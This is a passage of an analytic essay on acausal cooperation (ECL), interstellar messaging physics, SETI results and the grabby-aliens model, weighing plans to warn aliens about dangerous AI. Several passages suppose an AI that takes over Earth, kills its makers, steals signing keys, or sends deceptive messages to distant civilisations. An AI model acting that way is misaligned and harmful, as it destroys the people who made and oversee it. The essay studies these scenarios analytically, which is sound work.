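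This is a good reason to doubt that d is close to 1 for anyone but an exact copy, but a weaker reason to think that d is zero. Small differences make it hard to predict what one person will do on one day, yet an argument can still make a whole population somewhat more likely to act. For simplicity, Buhler treats a link as either present or absent, which makes links look more sensitive to small differences than they need to be.

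Large numbers could then make up for weak links. We should expect a thousand extra helpers from a thousand exact copies of us with d at 1, and the same number from a billion strangers with d at one in a million. But exact copies already share our hopes for the wider universe, so we have nothing to trade with them. We can trade with the strangers, but nobody knows how to measure their d. If it were one in a trillion, we should expect only a thousandth of a helper from a billion strangers.

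### Do linked agents share our values?

DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, raises a problem that remains however many agents there are. On his model of decision-making, agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. He therefore doubts that ECL should change what humans or early AIs do, and thinks it probably shouldn't change what advanced superintelligences do either.

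Buhler compares linked minds to similar animals. Two animals that look and behave exactly alike usually have a common ancestor, though evolution occasionally produces a close resemblance between unrelated species. By analogy, an agent that reasons just as Alice does probably has a similar origin, which has probably given it similar values. Buhler says that DiGiovanni makes the same case better.

This would matter because, under Treutlein's condition, the sacrifices of agents who share our values count against cooperating. The table extends Treutlein's square-root example to different values of k, the strength of our link with agents who share our values divided by the strength of our link with the others. It assumes that there are two equally common types of agent and that our choice determines what our own type does.

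| k | Share of resources to spend on the other type's aims | Benefit of cooperating, as a multiple of our resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 |
| 3 | 10% | 1.11 |
| 10 | 1% | 1.01 |
| 100 | 0.01% | 1.0001 |

The multiple is 1 + 1/k². Cooperating is as good as doubling our resources when k is 1, but only as good as having 1% more when k is 10, which would hardly justify the effort of working out what the other type wants. One supporter of ECL puts the benefit at 1.5 to 5 times his resources, so he must expect links with other types to be fairly strong, or other types to be numerous.

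A greater variety of values helps. With m other types, each as common as ours, the multiple becomes 1 + m/k². With a hundred other types, it would return to 2 even if k were 10. But each type would have to guess what a hundred others want. If every guess had only a 10% chance of being right and a wrong guess helped nobody, the multiple would fall to 1.01 again.

Buhler concludes that agents linked to Alice either roughly share her values, which leaves little to trade, or have values she can't predict. Unless somebody finds a way around this problem, he thinks she should act as if she had never heard of ECL. He also quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who strongly suspects that efforts at this kind of cooperation "will end up looking very misguided in hindsight" even if the decision theory behind them is right.

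The animal comparison leaves out how many agents there are of each kind. We can infer from it that an agent who closely resembles Alice probably shares her values, but ECL depends on the total across all agents. Suppose that for every near-twin of Alice, linked to her at 0.5, there are a billion unrelated reasoners, each linked to her at one in a million. Her choice is then evidence of half an extra helper among the near-twins and a thousand among the unrelated reasoners. Buhler could fairly object that these figures are invented, but neither side has a way to estimate the real ones.

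Supporters of ECL can also point to the sadists in Oesterheld's example, who reason just like the players who want dollars but have different values. They can add that even if we are linked to only a narrow group, its values might be fairly typical of evolved beings in general.

They also think agents could agree on a policy without having similar options. Each could commit to doing its best for the combined values of everyone who makes the same commitment. A civilisation with one spare radio dish and another with a thousand planets could both do this, although they would act very differently. This reply matters because hardly any alien would count as similar if similar agents had to face similar options. The reply depends on the commitment being as obvious to aliens as to readers of papers about ECL, and some critics doubt this.

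Supporters draw modest practical advice from this. According to *Implications of evidential cooperation in large worlds*, also by Finnveden, someone who wants certain values to spread through the universe should care somewhat less about whether those values or other universe-wide values win. Even this advice would go too far if k were large.

### A link is not a deal

In a deal, unlike in ECL, each side acts only if it predicts that the other will. The usual example is a hitchhiker stranded in the desert without cash. A selfish driver who reads people very well will take him to town only if she predicts that he will pay her $10,000 on arrival, so he gets the lift if he is the kind of person who would pay.

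Suppose that a distant partner predicts us correctly with probability a, and helps only if it expects us to help. Our helping then raises the chance that it helps by 2a − 1, which is nothing if a is 50% and 0.8 if a is 90%. If t is the probability that such a partner exists and wants what we are offering, we should help when

t × (2a − 1) × b > c.

If its help is worth ten times what we give up, and a is 90%, t must be above 12.5%.

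We know too little about aliens to say that t is nearly that high for any particular deal. For every civilisation that might reward us for transmitting, we can imagine another, perhaps one in hiding as the dark forest hypothesis predicts, that might reward us for staying silent. Only the difference between the two probabilities counts in favour of transmitting. The driver can study the hitchhiker's face, but a civilisation that has never encountered humans would have to predict us from general knowledge, and we would have to predict that it had done so.

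Soares sees a similar problem of trust between people and a boxed AI, but distant civilisations cannot inspect each other at all. Later AI systems might do better, because they could know far more about how civilisations and their machines develop. *Acausal normalcy* notes that written arguments or formal proofs about a partner take much less computation than simulations.

Some supporters of ECL nevertheless want to commit early, because a civilisation that studies its partners first could lose the link it hoped to use, like the player who hears from the postal worker.

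But early commitments can require sacrifices later. DiGiovanni observes that once the hitchhiker reaches the cash machine, he would be better off not paying, even though his earlier self needed the driver to predict that he would. The hitchhiker has at least received his lift, but a civilisation that binds itself to help unknown partners might keep giving up resources even though no partner ever offered anything in return.

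A commitment also fixes a policy when the agents making it know least. Few adults would want to be bound by a policy they chose as children, and an AI that bound itself in its first week might be in a similar position. Two agents that commit separately can also prevent a deal that would benefit both. If each resolves, before it knows about the other, to accept no less than 60% of the gains, no split can satisfy both. *Implications of evidential cooperation in large worlds* raises the possibility of keeping early AIs away from these topics until they are more competent.

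### What a broadcast would be evidence of

How much we could learn from our own decision to transmit depends on who else faces the same choice. If the benefit we want is to hear from somebody, only civilisations whose signals could reach us count. Let N be their number, s the chance that we would detect any one of them if it transmitted, and v the value to us of doing so. Provided that detections are rare, EDT recommends transmitting when

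N × d × s × v > c.

The table uses invented figures and sets s at one in a thousand.

| Who faces the same choice | N | d | Extra transmitters to expect | How many times c contact must be worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies of the senders | 0 | 1 | 0 | No value is enough |
| Civilisations persuaded by the same argument about linked choices | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1,000 |
| All civilisations with radio, fairly weak link | 1,000 | 0.01 | 10 | 100 |
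| All civilisations with radio, very weak link | 1,000 | 0.00001 | 0.01 | 100,000 |

Enlarging the group raises N but usually lowers d, so a bigger group isn't always better. The right row depends on why the senders transmit, so they can't just pick the most favourable one. If they transmit because of an argument they read about decision theory, the second row describes them better than the third. If they do it out of a curiosity they have already noticed in themselves, d may be close to zero in every row.

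For ECL, N could be so large that even the smallest d would be enough, provided that transmissions did more good than harm and k wasn't too high.

An AI deciding whether to spare its makers belongs to none of these groups, because it faces a different choice. A human decision would be evidence about the AI's decision only if both followed from a more general policy, such as treating the weak as one would want the strong to treat oneself. Humans have better ways to follow that policy than sending radio messages, such as treating animals well.

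Whichever group is the right one, the signal adds no evidence about what similar civilisations are doing. If a storm destroyed the transmitter just after the senders had irrevocably decided to use it, they would have as much reason as before to think similar civilisations were transmitting. If they called off the broadcast to save money, they would have reason to think the others had done the same.

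## How far a message can be heard and whether it can be read

Linked choices don't depend on anyone receiving a message, but a plea for help, a warning or a description of human values can influence aliens only if they can pick the signal out of the noise and work out what it means.

### How a signal fades

A dish concentrates radio waves into a beam. Engineers describe the beam's strength by its effective radiated power, which is the power a transmitter radiating equally in all directions would need to appear as bright to a receiver in the beam. The Arecibo radar had a one-megawatt transmitter, and its dish raised the effective power to 2 × 10¹³ watts, the figure Sheikh and colleagues use. The width of a beam is roughly the distance it has travelled multiplied by the wavelength and divided by the diameter of the dish. With 12.6-centimetre waves and a 305-metre dish, Arecibo's beam was about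 1/2,400 as wide as the distance it had travelled.

The beam spreads as it travels. If W is the effective power and d the distance, the power that reaches each square metre is

W / (4πd²).

At twice the distance, a receiver collects a quarter as much. The receiver also has to beat its own noise, which has a power of k × T × B. Here k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the receiver's noise temperature, and B is the bandwidth, or the range of frequencies it lets in. A narrow bandwidth lets in less noise but limits the data rate, the number of bits that get through each second. *SETI* (2011), a paper on interstellar transmission rates, uses Claude Shannon's formula for this limit, B × log₂(1 + S/N), where S/N is the ratio of signal to noise. A channel one hertz wide can therefore carry at most one bit a second when signal and noise are equally strong. To achieve that, a recipient needs a collecting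 area of

4πd² × k × T × B / W.

The table applies this to an Arecibo-class radar and a receiver with a noise temperature of 20 kelvin.

| Target | Collecting area (square metres) | Diameter of dish | Width of the beam on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxima Centauri, 4.25 light years | 0.28 | 0.6 metres | 110 times the Earth–Sun distance |
| Star 100 light years away | 155 | 14 metres | 0.04 light years |
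| Star 1,000 light years away | 15,500 | 140 metres | 0.4 light years |
| Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years | 10¹¹ | 350 kilometres | 1,000 light years |

These are the smallest receivers that could work in theory. *Costs and Difficulties of Large-Scale 'Messaging'* (Billingham and Benford, 2011) assumes that a signal must be about ten times as strong as the noise to be read reliably, which makes the required receiver areas ten times as large and the diameters about three times as large. Zaitsev estimates that Arecibo could have sent 1,000 bits a second to a receiver with an area of one square kilometre 70 light years away, which is close to what the formula gives with this tenfold margin.

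### Will advanced recipients have larger receivers?

Readers of *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* asked whether a message could reach Andromeda, and whether anyone there would need an antenna the size of a solar system to receive it. A defender of the warning answered that advanced civilisations will have larger receivers, which will make up for the distance.

The defender's argument is reasonable if we consider only the size of the dish. Its diameter grows only in proportion to the distance, and 350 kilometres is tiny compared with a solar system. If Andromeda has about 100 billion stars spread over a disc 150,000 light years wide, the beam would also cover a few million of them at once.

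But a dish that large covers very little of the sky at a time. From Andromeda, its view would be less than one light year wide at our distance, and covering the Milky Way would take about ten billion such views. The recipients would have to be looking at the Sun already, or have the computing power to watch billions of spots at once.

The other difficulty is that the warning is meant for civilisations that a harmful program might still deceive. One reader asked whether a civilisation much more advanced than ours would already have an aligned AI, or be an AI itself. A civilisation at our stage with a 100-metre dish could read one bit a second from an Arecibo-class radar at about 700 light years, or 225 with Billingham and Benford's margin. Larger receivers therefore help a request for rescue, where the sender wants powerful recipients, much more than they help a warning.

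Miller and Turchin also suggest using gravity to focus the signal. According to Vidal and colleagues, the region where the Sun's gravity can do this begins 547 times as far from the Sun as Earth is. Voyager 1, the most distant spacecraft, has covered less than a third of that distance in almost 50 years.

### Which transmitters are left?

Arecibo's collapse removed the strongest of the three radars on Zaitsev's list. The second is the 70-metre dish at Goldstone in California, with a 480-kilowatt transmitter. Its shorter waves form a tight beam, giving it an effective power of about 10¹³ watts by Billingham and Benford's formula, half of Arecibo's. The dish serves NASA's Deep Space Network and its planetary radar (Walker 2023, *Deep Space Network*). It was damaged in 2025, and NASA has since completed its investigation (Russell 2026, *NASA Concludes Antenna Mishap Investigation, Releases Report*).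 Any plan to use this radar can work only if it is back in service. The third radar, near Evpatoria in Russian-occupied Crimea, has an effective power of about 10¹² watts.

Smaller dishes are more readily available. In August, NASA (2026) announced a new 34-metre antenna at its California site. With a 20-kilowatt transmitter, a dish of that size would have an effective power of roughly 7 × 10¹⁰ watts, about 1/300 of Arecibo's. To read one bit a second from it, a recipient at Proxima Centauri would need a 10-metre dish, and a recipient in Andromeda would need a dish about half as wide as the Earth.

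(The network's largest dishes are much stronger than this. Sheikh and colleagues' detection distance of 65 light years for the network assumes an effective power of 965 megawatts. But a 400-kilowatt transmitter on a 70-metre dish should reach about 5 × 10¹¹ watts, which would put the distance above 1,000 light years.)

Sending a short message from someone else's dish is cheap. Centauri Dreams' *Freelancing an Interstellar Message* (2016) puts the cost of the whole Cosmic Call project at about $100,000, much of it from small donations. A purpose-built beacon is far more expensive. Billingham and Benford estimate that one with a range of 1,000 light years would cost $6.8 billion if it ran continuously and $1.2 billion if it sent short pulses, because equipment can deliver power more cheaply in brief bursts. They point out that astronomers could build an array able to search the whole Galaxy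 for other civilisations' beacons for about $2 billion.

*Messaging with Cost Optimized Interstellar Beacons* (2008) puts the effective power needed to signal beyond 1,000 light years at more than 10¹⁷ watts, or 5,000 times Arecibo's. At that range, senders can't easily tell which planets have life, so they would have to sweep whole regions of the sky. Broadcasting in every direction at once is harder still. *Intermittent Signals and Planetary Days in SETI* (2021) calculates that sending about one bit a second this way to the thousand or so stars within 100 light years would take 10¹³ watts of real power, the output of 10,000 large power stations.

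### Radio or laser?

Laser light has a much shorter wavelength than radio, so a modest telescope can form a very tight beam. *The Physics of Interstellar Travel* (Bailer-Jones, 2026) compares two 10-watt transmitters, each one metre across, on a spacecraft at Proxima Centauri. The radio transmitter delivers one photon to a 70-metre dish on Earth about every six minutes. The laser delivers two photons a second to a 10-metre telescope, which has a fiftieth of the dish's area. In laboratory experiments, a single photon has carried 10 to 20 bits.

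Borisenko expects benevolent neighbours to use a laser station with a 20-metre telescope and sixteen 2-kilowatt lasers. Nobody has built such a station, but he calculates that it could send 25,600 bits a second to a similar telescope 100 light years away. By Zaitsev's figures, Arecibo could have sent about 490 bits a second over that distance, to a receiver 3,000 times larger.

The tight beam is also hard to aim. At 100 light years, Borisenko's beam would be only about a third as wide as the distance from Earth to the Sun, so the sender would have to know where the planet would be a century later. In Andromeda, the beam would be about 0.13 light years wide and would probably miss every star. Interstellar dust weakens visible light more than radio, and the recipient has to separate the laser from the glare of the sender's star. A laser is therefore the better choice for a known planet, but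 radio leaves more room for error when the sender has to guess where the recipients live.

### Being noticed and being read

If a signal is too weak to read, a listener can still detect it by adding up its energy over several hours. This averages away the ones and zeros, so the listener learns that something is transmitting but not what the message is. Billingham and Benford calculated the maximum distances for detecting and for reading the slower part of Cosmic Call 1, which ran at 100 bits a second.

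| Receiver | Can read the message up to | Can notice its energy up to |
|---|---|---|
| 70-metre dish | 3 light years | 108 light years |
| Array on the scale of the Square Kilometre Array | 19 light years | 648 light years |

All four target stars were more than 50 light years away, so recipients with our equipment might notice the message but couldn't read it. Zaitsev's more optimistic figure of 60 bits a second for the same transmitter depends mainly on a receiver roughly nine times as large. Even with a strong enough signal, recipients would have to guess the bit rate and work out that two slightly different frequencies stood for one and zero.

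Billingham and Benford recommend a simple steady tone for getting noticed. Wright explains that confining a signal to a very narrow range of frequencies, or to a very short pulse, makes it stand out from natural radiation. A narrow range also marks the signal as artificial, because the moving atoms in a cloud of gas spread any natural signal over a wider one. A pure tone carries no message, so a sensible broadcast would combine a tone with a slower, repeated text, and continue long enough for anyone who noticed it to build a better receiver.

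A single short message is also easy to miss. Astronomers searching for signals typically observe a star for three five-minute periods. If aliens looked at the Sun for 15 minutes once a year, they would have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of catching a single four-hour transmission. Equipment that monitors billions of frequencies at once doesn't help if it is pointing elsewhere. Even if the aliens caught the message, they might dismiss it as a fault, because astronomers rarely trust a signal that doesn't repeat.

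Suppose instead that one transmitter cycled through 1,000 stars, transmitting to each for ten minutes a week for ten years. Aliens who observed the Sun for an hour at a random time each week would have about a 97% chance of catching at least one transmission. If they looked for an hour only once a year, their chance would be about 7%, so transmitting for years is of limited use unless the listeners also look often.

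Dividing a transmitter's time among many stars also limits how much it can send to each. At one bit a second, Cosmic Call 1's encyclopaedia of 370,967 bits would take just over four days to send to one star without a break. In weekly ten-minute instalments it would take almost twelve years, and the recipients would have to catch every instalment.

### Teaching a language from nothing

The Arecibo message was a picture made of 1,679 bits, a number chosen because it is the product of two primes, 23 and 73. A recipient who noticed this could arrange the bits into a rectangle in only two ways, one of which shows the figures. The person who defended the warning to aliens also favoured starting with two-dimensional images, sent line by line like an old television signal.

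*A Protocol for Messaging to Extraterrestrial Intelligence* objects that pictures rely on the recipients being able to see. Creatures that evolved underground, for instance, might never have developed vision. They could still plot the bits and study the pattern, as we study radio maps of the sky, but they might not recognise a stick figure as a drawing of a body. The paper recommends short, simple messages, with the basic definitions repeated more often than anything that depends on them.

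Mathematical primers teach by example. A primer might begin with rows of dots to define the numbers and then give many true equations containing an unknown symbol. "2 ? 2 = 4" could mean addition or multiplication, but adding "2 ? 3 = 5" rules out multiplication. Once readers know some arithmetic, the primer can introduce units, chemical elements and physical facts that they can check.

Yvan Dutil and Stéphane Dumas wrote a primer of this kind for Cosmic Call, building on work by the mathematician Hans Freudenthal. It starts with numerals and operators and goes on to the make-up of Earth's atmosphere and the colours humans see. They hoped it would let recipients ask questions and reply. The writer Michael Chorost, who researched the project, writes on Centauri Dreams that nobody can know whether they succeeded without testing the primer on an alien.

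CosmicOS, which Miller and Turchin mention as a possible language for their warning, is essentially a programming language. It introduces logic and arithmetic, then uses small programs to simulate situations that are hard to define in symbols. A reader can check a guess about what a symbol means by working out what the program would do. CosmicOS is therefore an awkward choice for a message that tells aliens never to run programs from Earth. Cautious recipients could work through simple examples by hand, but to follow a long simulation they would have to run it.

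### Tests on human readers

One reader asked whether physicists who had never seen CosmicOS could decipher it without a guide. The warning's defender knew of no test of this, but thought the language would be manageable because hackers have broken much harder codes. The reader replied that codebreaking is a different task, because codebreakers usually know that the hidden text is in a human language and will make sense once they find the key. An English speaker who had never come across the idea of a writing system like Chinese might find plain Chinese harder to understand than encrypted English.

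*A Protocol for Messaging to Extraterrestrial Intelligence* proposes a website where people would write messages under common rules and strangers would try to decode them. For example, students in the United States and China could exchange messages and learn which of their assumptions the other group did not share. The paper reports no results from this plan.

If human physicists can't understand a message in such a test, it is unlikely to work on aliens. Success would be weaker evidence about aliens, because all human readers have similar bodies and senses, and most know what a promise is. Testing is cheap compared with building a beacon, and needs no transmitter.

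### Could a message express a promise?

A message proposing cooperation must convey more than arithmetic. Miller and Turchin's rule, for example, is about rewarding AIs that have treated their makers well. Logic can express "if", "not" and "more", and the recipients could learn units of time from the signal itself. A simulation in which one agent assembles another might convey "maker". "Treated well" is harder to convey because it depends on what the makers want.

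Recipients could understand what a simulation shows and still not know why it was sent. Suppose a message shows an AI destroying its makers, after which a third party destroys the AI. The recipients could take this as history, a prediction, a request or a threat. Adding a second case, in which the makers survive and the third party rewards the AI, would make it clearer that the third party's response depends on what the AI does. But the recipients still wouldn't know whether the senders were asking them to act or promising to act themselves. The senders would have to teach that difference separately in a primer, perhaps through many examples in which an agent announces an action and later performs it.

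A warning could also be misread. A sequence showing a signal leaving Earth, a machine running it and the population falling to zero could look like a boast about a weapon. The simplest useful version is probably a rule about signals, such as "do not run programs from this star". A recipient that understood only this rule could protect itself without knowing why the senders cared. Borisenko hopes to receive advice on how young civilisations fail, but concedes that such failures may be hard to explain in a small message.

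A message that is hard for aliens to understand also has less influence on an AI on Earth. The AI can read the English version, but it has less reason to fear consequences if the aliens can't read theirs. If only a tenth of the recipients in the earlier example understood the broadcast, the AI's estimate of its chance of facing consequences would rise from 0.1% to 0.1004%, instead of to 0.104%.

### Sincerity

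Recipients could confirm that a message's mathematics was right, that the signal came from the Sun's direction, and that Earth's atmosphere matched the description. These checks would not show whether the senders intended to keep their promises. Borisenko admits that recipients have no physical way to verify the data they receive, and thinks a network of civilisations would have to rely on strict honesty. But a civilisation receiving its first message from Earth would not know whether the senders had been honest in the past.

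A warning is easier to trust than a promise because it is less useful to a deceiver. Suppose a recipient thinks that half of all senders are honest. If half of the honest senders would warn against running programs received from space, but only 1% of the dishonest ones would, a recipient who gets this warning should be 98% confident that the sender is honest. A friendly promise that both kinds of sender would make equally often should leave that confidence at 50%. Dishonest warnings are still possible, for instance from an AI that wanted aliens to ignore a rival's signals.

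The order of arrival provides another check. All signals travel at the speed of light, so a warning sent before an AI takes over arrives before anything the AI sends. A civilisation that recorded the warning would know to distrust later messages. A digital signature could show that two messages were signed with the same secret key, but not who was in charge, because an AI that had taken over Earth could probably obtain the key.

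People usually learn whether to trust each other through conversation and experience. With a recipient 50 light years away, each question and answer would take a century. Vidal and colleagues describe a suggestion to send a large language model, so that recipients could ask it questions without waiting. A small model with 7 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, would take about 11 months to send at Zaitsev's rate for Arecibo. The model could explain a promise far better than a primer, but the recipients would have to run a stranger's program before they had any reason to trust the sender.

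## Who could be listening, and when

Even a strong, clear and sincere message needs a recipient. Nobody has found one, but we have learned much more from the searches so far about powerful transmitters than about listeners.

### What searches have ruled out

The largest search, Breakthrough Listen, began in July 2015 with $100 million for ten years. MacMahon and Czech (2026), in *The First Decade of Breakthrough Listen*, describe its most promising candidate, a signal from the direction of Proxima Centauri that passed every test the team then had. The team later found similar signals when the telescope was pointing elsewhere and concluded that the source was human.

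How much we can conclude from the silence depends on the weakest transmitter each search could have detected. The table gives that transmitter's power in multiples of the Arecibo radar's effective power. The typical range for Breakthrough Listen's targeted surveys comes from *All-Sky Ultra-Narrowband Spectral Imaging with the OVRO-LWA* (2026), which also reports a search that images the whole visible sky at once. *A Wideband Technosignature Search of 210,191 Nearby Main-sequence Stars* (2026) uses a sky survey by the Very Large Array in New Mexico. *Results of ten years of UCLA SETI searches* (Margot, 2026) covers a separate programme at the Green Bank telescope.

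| Search | Stars covered | Weakest detectable transmitter (Arecibo = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough Listen's targeted surveys | 1,327 in one early survey | 1, out to somewhere between 33 and 160 light years |
| Whole-sky imaging | Any in view | 6 at 33 light years, 600 at 330 |
| Very Large Array | 210,191 within 330 light years | 22 at Barnard's star, 6 light years away |
| UCLA | More than 70,000, out to 20,000 light years | 2,500 |

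The UCLA search recorded 100 million candidate signals, all attributed to humans. Margot concludes with 95% confidence that fewer than one star in 16,000 within 20,000 light years has a transmitter strong enough for the search to detect. That would still allow up to 630,000 such transmitters for every ten billion stars. A search can also miss a transmitter that is switched off or pointing away from Earth at the time.

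*Broadband Searches for Extraterrestrial Technological Intelligence* (2026) draws a firmer conclusion about nearby stars. Old Sun-like stars are too faint at radio wavelengths to appear in any survey, so astronomers would immediately have noticed one that did. This is a good argument against very bright transmitters, but the Very Large Array would have missed a copy of the Arecibo radar even at Barnard's star.

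The newest searches cover far more stars. Since 2022, Breakthrough Listen has used the MeerKAT array in South Africa while other astronomers use it for their own observations. Czech, MacMahon and colleagues (2026) report in *Breakthrough Listen's Automated Commensal Technosignature Survey with MeerKAT* that the survey has observed about 360,000 objects and adds some 29,000 a month, usually observing each for less than five minutes. The team is still analysing the data. At this rate, it would take about 90 years to observe all 32 million stars on its list. Kipping (2025), in *Solar Hegemony*, repeats a comparison of everything searched so far to one large bathtub of water out of all Earth's oceans.

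We can learn little from this about who might receive a message, because a planet covered in radio telescopes but without a powerful transmitter would look just like an empty one.

### Replies within 25 years

A reply within 25 years has to come from within 12.5 light years. About 33 known stars are that close, including two white dwarfs, which are the remains of dead stars. The last two rows of the table assume that stars are equally common further out.

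| Longest wait for a reply | Greatest distance (light years) | Stars within that distance |
|---|---|---|
| 8 years | 4 | 0 |
| 10 years | 5 | 3 |
| 25 years | 12.5 | about 33 |
| 100 years | 50 | about 2,000 |
| 1,000 years | 500 | about 2 million |

Many forecasts now put AI that outperforms people at nearly every task only years or a few decades away. If it arrives within eight years, no reply from another star can come first. If it takes 25 years, a reply could come first only if somebody is listening at one of those 33 stars. Even if one star in a thousand had listeners, the chance of that would be about 3%.

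Most of these stars may be poor candidates, because twenty-two are red dwarfs, small and dim stars that Kipping argues rarely host observers like us. Red dwarfs make up three-quarters of all stars and will shine for trillions of years, yet we orbit a yellow star and live in the first 0.1% of the era of stars. He finds that luck alone explains these two facts about 1,600 times less well than his best alternative, in which the lightest stars don't produce observers. Excluding the red dwarfs would leave seven stars roughly like the Sun within 12.5 light years, and one of them, Epsilon Eridani, is less than a billion years old. Luyten's star, which METI International chose for its 2017 message, is a red dwarf.

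### The grabby aliens model

In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) also start from how early humanity appeared in the universe's history, but infer that the nearest aliens we could notice are extremely far away.

Their argument uses an idea that the physicist Brandon Carter published in 1983. To produce a civilisation, life may have to pass through several hard steps, each of which would usually take much longer than a planet stays habitable. If there are n hard steps, the chance that life completes them all within a time T is proportional to

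Tⁿ.

With six steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long is 2⁶, or 64, times as likely to produce a civilisation. Since 95% of stars outlive the Sun, most civilisations should appear on long-lived planets in the distant future.

Hanson and colleagues estimate n from Earth's history. On planets where life succeeds, the hard steps tend to divide the available time into n + 1 equal parts. Earth has about 5.4 billion years between first becoming habitable and no longer supporting complex life, and 1.1 billion of them remain. If that remainder is a typical part, n is 5.4/1.1 − 1, or about 4. If the typical part is instead the time life took to appear, perhaps 0.4 billion years, n is about 12. They use 6 as a middle estimate and 3 to 12 as the plausible range. More than 99% of civilisations should then arise after today, unless there are very few hard steps and planets don't stay habitable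 for long.

"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" attributes humanity's early appearance in the universe's history to a deadline. "Grabby" civilisations expand quickly, visibly change the regions they control and prevent new civilisations from arising there. Any civilisation that arises independently must therefore do so before the grabby ones have filled the universe.

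The model's remaining inputs also come from observation. The present date serves as a sample of when grabby civilisations begin, even if humans never become one. We can estimate how fast they spread from the fact that we see none of them. If they spread slowly, we would probably see huge regions they had altered, so speeds below about a third of the speed of light fit our observations badly. At close to the speed of light, their light would arrive only shortly before they did, and few civilisations would see them coming.

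On these assumptions, grabby civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe. Each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, most of them much smaller than ours, in a territory roughly 0.4 to 2.5 billion light years across. If our descendants expand too, they should meet a grabby civilisation in about 200 million to 2 billion years.

Quiet civilisations could be much closer. But if there are six hard steps and quiet civilisations last a million years, the model implies that we should expect another one in our galaxy now only if more than ten million quiet civilisations arise for every grabby one. Humanity's chance of spreading through the universe would then presumably be below one in ten million.

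### Do the hard steps exist?

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, question whether the hard steps were improbable. The usual candidates, including the origins of life, complex cells and animals, each seem to have happened only once, which suggests they were improbable. But a trait can also appear unique because every other lineage that had it has died out. Complex life may have evolved fairly readily once conditions were suitable, such as when there was enough oxygen. In that case, we arose late in Earth's habitable period because humans could not have lived here much earlier.

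They don't claim to have ruled out hard steps, and they accept that the five most popular candidates are spaced fairly evenly through Earth's history, as Carter's model predicts. But if they are right, the power law doesn't hold and civilisations may be far more common than Hanson and colleagues think.

Kipping's red dwarf argument is a rival explanation for why we appeared so early, and it doesn't require grabby aliens. Hanson and colleagues object that it assumes advanced life can arise only in conditions like Earth's, and not, for example, on ocean planets. Even if no planet stayed habitable for more than ten billion years, six hard steps would put us in roughly the earliest tenth of civilisations, which would hardly need a special explanation.

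In 2026 Kipping proposed a simpler model without hard steps. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, supposes that each galaxy has a small, constant chance of launching something that spreads and stops new observers from arising, such as self-copying probes. If λ is the rate of launches, the share of the universe filled by now is

f = 1 − e^(−kλ),

where k depends on how fast the probes travel and when the first could have set out. At a tenth of the speed of light, they fill half the universe if one galaxy in a million has ever launched them. Near the speed of light, one in a billion is enough. The launch sites would be about 1.5 billion light years apart in the slow case and 15 billion in the fast one, so even within this simple model the distance to the nearest expanders is very uncertain.

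A tenfold increase in λ raises f from 50% to 99.9%. We can't rule out a nearly full universe just because nobody has overrun us, since any observers in one would live in the remaining gaps and see what we see. Another school of anthropic reasoning gives more weight to universes with more observers. If civilisations arise in proportion to λ and survive only in the unfilled part, their number is proportional to λe^(−kλ), which is greatest when f is about 63%. That is fairly close to Hanson and colleagues' estimate, but the result depends on a disputed rule for weighting universes.

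### Could the neighbours be quiet?

The case for distant aliens also assumes that we would notice expansion. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machine civilisations might spread without doing anything visible from across a galaxy, so an empty sky would be weak evidence that nobody has spread. It recommends looking for artefacts, for instance in images of the Moon. Vidal and colleagues cite research suggesting that we are unlikely to find artefacts more than four million years old on Earth, because erosion and moving tectonic plates destroy them. A probe in the Solar System is the only kind of recipient that could answer a message within hours.

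In *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, Vallstrom (2026) expects advanced societies to stay at home. In rich countries, using more resources adds very little to well-being. If the same is true of older societies, they would gain almost nothing by settling a galaxy, and many could live near us unnoticed. He also expects them to become more cooperative as they grow richer, which is encouraging for anyone asking for help.

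But Vallstrom's argument works only if nearly every society behaves this way. In Kipping's model, one exception per million galaxies is enough to fill half the universe. An AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible would value the billionth galaxy as much as the first. Vallstrom thinks AIs will face the same pressure to cooperate as living things, but an AI with no rivals might face very little.

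If Borisenko is right that somebody lives within 30 light years, a reply could come within 60 years, but if only grabby civilisations exist, it would probably take hundreds of millions of years.

### Too young to hear or too old to need a warning

A recipient also has to be at the right stage of technological development. Humans have had radio telescopes since the 1930s and may soon build a superintelligence, so the period in which we could both hear a warning about AI and still need it may last about a century.

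Other civilisations are unlikely to be in that century now. Vidal and colleagues cite an estimate that 75% of stars in the Galaxy's habitable zone are older than the Sun. If civilisations develop radio at times spread evenly over five billion years, the chance that a given one is in its vulnerable century when our signal passes is 100 in five billion, or one in 50 million.

A civilisation with a 100-metre dish could read an Arecibo-class signal from up to about 700 light years away, and there are roughly 6 million stars within that range. The table shows the expected number of civilisations listening within it, assuming that we transmit briefly to every star and that every civilisation that can listen is doing so.

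| How long a civilisation can use the message | If 1% of stars ever develop radio | If 0.01% do |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.0012 | 0.000012 |
| 10,000 years | 0.12 | 0.0012 |
| 1 million years | 12 | 0.12 |

The first row applies to a warning. Even if one star in a hundred develops a civilisation with radio, the chance of reaching one in time to warn it is only about one in 800. Repeating the warning would help more than strengthening it, because a broadcast that lasted a million years would reach about 12 civilisations in their vulnerable century. Andromeda has many more stars, but a civilisation there at our stage would not have the 350-kilometre dish it would need to detect the warning.

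The later rows apply to requests for help or descriptions of our values, which an older civilisation could still act on. If civilisations listen for a million years, only one listener in 10,000 is in its first century of listening. The rest have probably built powerful AI or been replaced by it. Vallstrom also expects AIs to replace old societies. If most civilisations lose control of their AI, most recipients may be AIs that killed their makers, and these are unlikely to respond well to an appeal on behalf of humanity.

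### Benefits that can wait

Distant recipients would respond too late to rescue anyone from a disaster this century. Restoring people later is less urgent, because somebody revived after 200 million years would not have experienced the wait. The rescuers would still need detailed records stored outside the message, and the message could only point to those records.

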